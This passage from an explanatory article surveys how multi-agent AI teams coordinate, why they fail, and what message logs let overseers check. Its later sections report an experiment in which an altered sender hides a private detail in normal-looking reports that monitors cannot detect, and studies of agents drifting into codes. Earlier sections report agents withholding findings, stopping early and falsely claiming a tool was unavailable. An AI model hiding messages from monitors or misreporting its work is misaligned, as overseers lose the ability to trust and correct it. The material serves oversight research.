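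| One continuous executor | A single lead agent planned, assigned, reviewed and merged | It had too many roles, stopped starting workers and declared the job finished too early |

In the design that Cursor kept, planners divide the project among subplanners, who can divide it further. Workers never message one another. Each works on its own copy of the code and sends one report to the planner that set the task. The report covers what the worker did, what it found, any concerns, and anything it did differently from the instructions. A planner keeps receiving these reports even after it considers its part finished, so a late finding can still change the plan. Cursor removed an agent that checked and merged the workers' output, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

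On another task, this design let two planners that didn't know about each other each build a different version of the same component. By the summer of 2026, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* described a new version of the system with several kinds of shared record. Planners write their decisions in common design documents, and code that depends on a decision refers to the document. The agents also keep a short guide to surprises they have met, which the software shows to every new agent.

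The most unusual way Cursor's agents communicate is through the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. When an agent changes a central piece of code, it leaves a comment explaining why. Everything that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and the agents responsible for those parts find the comment when they look into the errors. The agent that made the change therefore doesn't have to know who needs the message. A diagnosis team has no equivalent, since no error appears when the hardware agent leaves the fans out of its report.

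Cursor compared the old and new versions of its multi-agent system on rebuilding SQLite, a widely used database program, from its manual. Both versions used the same models and had the same amount of time, and the agents didn't know about the test suite used to grade them. After four hours, the new version passed 73–85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11–77%. With Grok 4.5, the old version had more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' edits before Cursor stopped it, while the new one had fewer than 1,000. This is a better comparison than most companies publish, but Cursor changed the instructions, the version control system and the review process along with the shared documents, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. Cursor also didn't grade any runs by a single agent.

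Locks worked better in an experiment at Anthropic. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, had 16 agents write a compiler for the C programming language without an orchestrator or messages. An agent claimed a task by creating a small file named after it, and the version control system Git rejected any other agent's attempt to claim the same task. The agents otherwise shared only the code and their progress notes. In two weeks and for just under $20,000, they produced a compiler that could build the Linux operating system. Much of the difference is probably because Carlini's agents locked only their own tasks, while Cursor's all had to lock the same file.

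The method failed for a time when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test program rather than by adding messages. The program compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new compiler. The agents then ran into different bugs and could work in parallel again.

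### One writer, several advisers

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, avoids most of these conflicts by letting only one agent write. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes how other agents review or advise. A reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, and about 58% of those bugs are severe.

The review works best when the reviewer knows nothing about the writer's earlier work. According to Yan, a reviewer without the original instructions is freer to question them, and it can notice details better because its context is short. The writer then decides which criticisms to accept based on what it knows about the user's wishes. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer with the full history, but the explanation fits the theory of combining independent evidence.

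When a weaker model consults a stronger one at Cognition, it sends its entire context, because a model that doesn't understand the problem can't judge which part of its evidence matters. If an important file is still missing, the stronger model tends to guess by default, but it should tell the weaker model to read the file and ask again.

Cognition also lets a manager agent divide a large job among several Devins. The managers tended to assume that the other agents knew what they knew. By default, agents also didn't send messages to their manager to be passed on to other agents, which Yan attributes to training that never required it. Yan's list of unsolved problems includes how an agent can report a discovery that should change what the other agents are doing. The network agent in the payment case has this problem with the location of db-2.

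### Direct messages since 2025

Some of the limits that Anthropic described in 2025 no longer apply to its coding tool, Claude Code. In February 2026 it gained "agent teams", whose members message one another directly and pick tasks from a shared list. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* contrasts them with subagents, which could report only to the agent that had started them. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* recommends teams for tasks such as debugging with competing hypotheses, and a single session or subagents for sequential work and edits to the same file. By October 2026, subagents could also message each other if Claude had given them names. Agent teams were still experimental and off by default.

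Each agent's mailbox is a file. The software confirms to the sender that a message has gone out only once it is in the receiver's file, so a message that can't be saved because the disk is full is not reported as sent. Cognition's agents communicate through an internal MCP server. A count of public Agent Cards would include neither arrangement.

Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. In September 2026, the company announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem together in a few days. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, called this kind of behaviour very difficult to train. Schmid (2026), in *How Agents Manage Other Agents*, says that better models have made direct messages between agents practical.

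In the most detailed recent case, Anthropic set out to write the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, several attempts failed before Claude received access to Prove2Me, a platform built by outside researchers. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory involved, describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs, so that many agents can work on different branches. Using the platform, Claude finished in 11 days in August 2026.

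Anthropic published a second run in November, this time without Prove2Me. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) describes how it went:

1. One lead agent and 999 helpers received 60 statements to prove. Within ten minutes, the lead agent had set up five tables in a shared database, for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work.
2. It assigned 16 or 17 agents to each statement. After 27 minutes the team had proved three. The helpers judged 47 others too hard for the time available, so the lead agent put these aside and moved nearly everyone to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes.
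3. The team returned to the harder statements, and the helpers increasingly created and claimed subtasks without waiting for the lead agent.
4. About 750 helpers worked on the last major obstacle, which they split into 2,418 subtasks. One agent had earlier put the chance of finishing this part below 1%.

The whole run took 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the first. The simpler form of coordination may not be the reason, because the run also used a newer model and 47 auxiliary results from the earlier proof. Still, the run shows that current models can design a working protocol for a thousand agents with very little human help.

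Mathematical results in Lean are also unusually easy to share. An agent can use another agent's theorem without knowing its proof, and Lean rejects invalid proofs. The message is short, complete and checkable, unlike the hardware agent's report about the fans.

### What companies leave out

These companies all sell models or coding tools and have little reason to report on a team that failed and was never fixed. Their reports of success can also become outdated quickly. In January 2026, Lin wrote that hundreds of workers shared one codebase with minimal conflicts, and according to the next report, the design had needed no further major changes. A few months later, Lin reported the 70,000 conflicts. The task and models were different, so both descriptions may be accurate, but someone who read only the first two reports would have thought the problem was solved.

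Outsiders can check some results. Willison, a programmer and blogger, reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code Carlini's agents wrote and was generally impressed, comparing it to the work of a strong undergraduate team. But reviewing the code can't show whether one agent would have done as well for the same money.

The published projects are also atypical. Yan points out that browsers and compilers have a simple test of success, which most software lacks. Ordinary agents work on a much smaller scale, or did until recently. *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, published in The Decoder, cites a late-2025 study in which 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

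### What failed runs have in common

Researchers who collect records of failed runs avoid some of this selection. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a classification of failures based on runs of seven publicly available multi-agent systems. Six experts read 150 records and refined the categories until they agreed on how to apply them, reaching a kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). OpenAI's o1 model, whose labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.77, then helped extend the collection to 1,642 records. The table shows how the failures divide among the 14 types.

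| Category | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Between agents (32%) | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
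| Checking the result (24%) | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Communication problems account for only part of the middle row, which makes up about a third of all failures. The largest type in that row, acting against one's own reasoning, can happen to an agent working alone. Not asking, ignoring input and withholding information add up to only about 10% of all failures. The shares also depend on the sample. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes an earlier version of MAST, based on about 200 records, in which failures between agents made up 37%.

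Withholding is probably more common than 0.85% in teams whose agents hold different facts. Cemri and colleagues used benchmark tasks that were not designed to split the evidence between agents, so most agents had little to withhold. An omission is also harder to spot than a repeated step, because the labeller has to know what the agent could have said. The experimenters knew this in Li and colleagues' hidden profiles, where failure to share was the main problem. MAST also covers research systems with models from 2024 and 2025, not commercial products.

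*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) addresses two of these weaknesses. It draws on more than 2,500 recorded runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in commercial coding tools. Each agent had its own private documents and acted for a different person or organisation. The scenarios were still artificial, and in some the agents had conflicting interests.

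Whether an agent contacted its colleagues depended mainly on the wording of the task. If the instructions named the colleague who held a missing document, the agent usually asked for it. If they didn't, the agent often asked nobody, although it could look up every colleague in a directory. In one legal case, the lead agent reported that it had not received an expert's report, but it had never contacted the colleague who had it. Lead agents also often submitted their work before colleagues had replied, especially in larger teams. The failure to ask that appeared in the hidden profiles evidently persists in newer models.

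When agents did get an answer, they accepted it without checking. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Private documents limit what an agent can check, but some mistakes would have been easy to catch. One agent said it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages through its command line. The rest of the team accepted this, and no agent tried to access the web again.

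## What message records show an overseer

If agents don't check one another's claims, someone outside the team has to, and messages make this easier. A single agent that reads all the logs might decide in its private reasoning that the new software is to blame and report only that conclusion. Agents that share their findings in text leave a record that a supervisor can read.

### Following a mistake through the log

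In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trace a wrong answer from a team that had to count the films two rankings had in common. The team answered five instead of six.

| Step | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| 12 | A browsing agent retrieves the rankings. *Demon Slayer* is tenth in the domestic one, just above *Wonder Woman 1984* |
| 16 | An assistant compares the rankings, but puts *Wonder Woman 1984* in the domestic top ten and leaves out *Demon Slayer* |
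| 19 | The team outputs the resulting count, five |

The table from step 12 is correct and the count in step 19 follows from the comparison, so the assistant made the mistake at step 16. A supervisor can tell this only because the log contains the table. If the browsing agent had sent only its own list of titles, nobody could tell from the log whether that list matched the web page.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar case. A program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent read this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error reached the final answer. The paper's method therefore checks whether each agent introduced an error, passed on an error it received or repaired it. Knowing only which steps depended on which did little to help locate mistakes, but adding these checks raised accuracy by another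 2.4–3.4 percentage points.

### How often a program finds the mistake

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues define the task, which they call failure attribution. Let $\tau$ be a failed run, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. $Z$ is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The mistake to find is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run:

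$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\,Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0} t$$

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts needed 84 hours to label them, or about 27 minutes per failure. GPT-4o was most accurate at identifying the agent responsible for a failure when it read the whole log at once, and at identifying the step where the error occurred when it read one step at a time. Even then, it found the right step in only 14.2% of cases. On logs of more than 90 steps, its accuracy was close to zero.

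Newer models and methods do much better:

| Who or what searched the log | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best method for each column | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, short logs | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, long logs | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 300 runs with planted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |
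| BLADE | 1,228 runs, most with planted errors | 66.8% | 57.6% |

The figures for Opus 5 come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Short logs average about 9 steps and long ones about 29. The percentages are based on only 28 long logs, so one log changes the result by 3.6 points.

Zheng and colleagues also found that small models seem to contain information that is missing from their answers. When prompted, Qwen 7B identified the faulty step in at most 14.3% of the short logs, while a simple classifier using the model's internal states identified it in 47.6%. But the classifier had the advantage of being trained on labelled failures from the same benchmark.

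Planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones. In one set of runs with planted errors, 59.5% of the decisions that BLADE flagged as introducing an error were the decisive mistake, compared with 11.9% on Who&When. In 636 of 811 runs from one system, a program could also have found the planted error without understanding the run, because a record of the orchestrator's instructions differed from the log only at that error. Guo and colleagues removed this record before testing to prevent this.

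The number of agents also affects how hard it is to attribute a failure. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent runs out of its test because programs already attribute nearly all failures in those runs correctly.

A supervisor may not need to know the exact step where a mistake occurred. With GLM-5.2, DeFA came within three steps of the mistake in 71.7% of Who&When cases, and asking the model to read the whole log did so in 68.5%. Most of these logs have at most ten steps, which makes coming within three easier than in a longer log. Zhang and colleagues also found that, over many failures of one system, even GPT-4o correctly identified the agent most often at fault. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve without trusting any single diagnosis.

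### When experts disagree about the cause

Some failures have no single right attribution. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every faulty step in 289 logs. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For instance, one thought an agent should have searched the web first, while another thought it was acceptable to start by writing code.

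Models had scored poorly mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer, according to In and colleagues. That can't be the whole explanation, because scores on Who&When have more than tripled while its labels stayed the same. But accepting only one answer does mean that a perfect score would partly reflect agreement with one group's judgement.

Which agent gets blamed also depends on the rule for assigning blame. Suppose the hardware agent misreports the fans and a verifier approves the report. Zhang and colleagues would blame the hardware agent, because its mistake came first. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would blame the verifier, because the team could still have recovered until the verifier approved the report. An engineer would probably want to fix both agents.

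### What to keep, and what it costs

Many logs record what agents wrote but not what they read. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes it impossible to reliably trace the failure to its source in at least 21% of cases in the Who&When benchmark. They collected 220 failures with complete records, including each agent's instructions and inputs. A program that could search these records identified the agent at fault in 66% of cases and the faulty step in 30%. When it had only the agents' outputs, it identified the agent in 54% and the step in 17%. Rerunning the system from suspicious points raised accuracy on steps to 33%.

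Agents' inputs take up much more space than their messages. Suppose each step adds 400 tokens and every agent rereads the whole conversation before it writes. After 100 steps the agents have written 40,000 tokens, but their inputs add up to about two million. Software can avoid most of this duplication by storing each message once and recording which agents saw it.

Programs can search logs cheaply. Guo and colleagues estimate that BLADE cost about $1.90 for all 1,228 runs. Checking BLADE's conclusions takes more work, because a person may have to open the same websites and files the agents did.

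Privacy is harder to solve, because a complete record of the hardware agent's inputs would include the sensor readings that the data-centre company refuses to export. Messages can also reveal private information. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) told a small model not to mention certain administrative details, but 18.8% of its messages mentioned at least one. A company therefore has to decide who may read the logs and how long to keep them, even if it stores only messages.

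### What a message may not reveal

An accurate message can still be a poor guide to why its sender acted. In some failed runs in the MAST collection, for example, agents acted against their own reasoning. Agents can also hide information in messages that look ordinary.

Pandey and colleagues tested whether a monitor could detect this from the messages alone. The sender, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, read an invented incident record and wrote a short report. A fixed program then used the report to send the incident to one of 16 destinations. They also altered the sender so that its reports conveyed one private yes-or-no detail as well, and ran 8,192 test rounds with each version. They scored each monitor on how well it distinguished altered from unaltered reports, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

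| | Unaltered sender | Altered sender | Better-disguised sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private detail recovered | 49.9% (chance) | 100% | 97.7% |
| Incidents routed correctly | 98.9% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| General monitors | – | 0.49–0.50 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Monitor that knew how the first alteration worked, given 16 reports | – | 0.97 | 0.54 |

The monitors had no record of which private details each report was based on. Pandey and colleagues prove that without such a record, a monitor may be unable to tell whether a sender reveals nothing or a great deal, even if it knows exactly how often the sender writes each message and how the receiver responds. Both kinds of sender can produce the same messages at the same frequencies. A monitor that knew both the code and the true private detail did detect the alterations.

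This experiment shows that normal-looking messages and good results are weak evidence that the messages contain no hidden information. It doesn't show how often agents conceal information on their own, because it used one small model, an artificial task and a sender that the researchers had altered.

Restricting the messages worked better than monitoring them. Pandey and colleagues reduced each report to the fields the receiving program used. Every incident still went to the same destination, but recovery of the private detail fell to 49.95%, which is chance level. They also proved a limit on how much any sender could convey through these fields without misrouting more incidents. The method only works if the receiver doesn't need free text.

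### When wording turns into shorthand

A supervisor can read a log only if the agents keep writing in a language people know. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) studies when agents stop doing so. In its game, one agent sees the symptoms of a cube-shaped alien and another has the list of treatments. The correct treatments change each round, so the agents have to keep talking, and each character they write takes one second. In some runs, they can also talk between rounds about how to communicate better, without a time penalty.

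With 2,000 seconds per round, teams of GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 kept to English and succeeded in 92% of rounds. With 150 seconds and discussions between rounds, they developed codes. For example, both `@L12gA` and `T1 lf gnt 12s` came to mean a gentle tone near all six faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. Most of these rounds still failed, but teams that could not discuss their language between rounds did even worse. The 150-second limit is severe, since 150 characters are enough for only about four sentences like "the fans in rack 7 stopped at 13:58".

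Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call the codes incomprehensible to people. They mainly measured how unlikely the messages were under a model of English, which shows that the wording was unusual but not that people couldn't learn it. New agents often learned a code from up to ten rounds of messages and actions, without seeing the discussions in which the others had agreed on it. A supervisor who kept those discussions could look up what some of the code means.

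Other experiments point the same way:

- Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, had GPT-4o describe one of ten images to a copy of itself. With about ten characters per description, an invented language led to the right flag 89% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary language. Receivers that didn't know about the invented language did 10–15 points worse on flags, and 30–40 points worse on images of geometric shapes.
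- In *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025), agents with a tight token budget wrote only 2.1% of their messages on science and engineering tasks as full text, and 48.9% as keywords.
- *From Signals to Structure* (2026) found that a sender could start using an old code for a different object, which made the receiver less accurate. A supervisor's dictionary would go out of date in the same way.

Drift is not inevitable, however. *SCARCE* (2026) found almost no change in phrasing over long runs of multi-agent coding systems, although it measured the agents' private reasoning rather than their messages. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), agents kept producing full descriptions, sometimes of more than 30 tokens, where people settled on short labels. Whether drift occurs probably depends largely on whether agents are penalized for long messages. A developer who penalizes agents for every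 token should therefore check from time to time that people can still read the log.

### What each kind of message leaves behind

| Messages | What a supervisor can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Agents' claims and the reasons they give | Findings nobody mentioned, and any hidden meaning |
| Fixed fields with sources | Each value against its source, and whether a field is empty | Anything the fields don't cover, usually including the agent's reasons |
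| A2A with its traceability extension | Requests, results, and which ones belong together | What the other company's agent read and how it reached its result |
| Internal model states | That a transfer took place, and its effect if someone runs an experiment | What the transfer contained |

For the payment team, the most useful record would combine fixed fields with a short free-text explanation. The hardware agent could enter the rack, the time and the log line, then explain why it thinks the fans matter. A supervisor could check the fields without trusting the explanation.

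A2A leaves a useful record of the exchange between companies. Since version 1.0, clients have been able to list their tasks and filter them by conversation. Before that, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client that lost its task identifiers lost the work. If the server still has them, the shop could now recover its question about db-2 and the data-centre company's answer, but not the readings behind the answer.

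The traceability extension adds identifiers that connect related requests across systems. Kang and Diponegoro point out that it does not define a log that would reveal tampering or a way to replay a decision. A company would have to add both.

Official standards cover parts of this problem. The Agent Network Protocol identifies agents with Decentralized Identifiers, a World Wide Web Consortium standard. These identifiers help establish who sent a message, but not whether it is true. Kang and Diponegoro also cite the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, as requiring auditability, human oversight and accountability. Neither specifies a common format for the messages agents exchange, so two companies that keep careful logs could still be unable to combine them after a failure.

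### Should messages have to be readable?

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives the basic argument for readable messages, which is that bystanders can follow an exchange in a shared language but not one in which agents pass internal states. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues strengthen the case with their finding that fully cooperative agents, with no monitor to evade, still developed codes because short messages helped. Llama-3.3-70B never invented a code itself but could partly learn one from Sonnet 4.6, so a few strong agents might change how a whole team writes.

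One argument against requiring agents to communicate in plain language is that it would give up some performance. *HyLaT* (2026) argues that text limits how much information agents can exchange, and combines text with internal states. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) develops compact symbols by rewarding correct answers per token. This training keeps symbols that help the models reason, whether or not people understand them.

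The drawbacks of readable messages depend on the task. In the alien game, agents with enough time did very well in English, so readability made their messages longer but didn't make their decisions worse. Most teams that analyse documents or write code have time for a few more sentences. Longer messages would be a bigger problem for agents that must react within a fraction of a second or exchange very large amounts of evidence. Developers can also train agents to write readable messages. The survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Optima, a method that trains agents for task success, short messages and readability at the same time.

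Readable messages don't guarantee honesty, as the experiment by Pandey and colleagues shows. But a supervisor can check a readable claim against its source, which is much harder with an internal state.

A rule about wording alone would therefore achieve little against a dishonest agent. It would be more useful if it also required agents to cite sources and companies to keep a protected record of what each agent had read. When another company won't share that record, fixed fields are safer because they limit what a message can carry, even if nobody notices anything suspicious.
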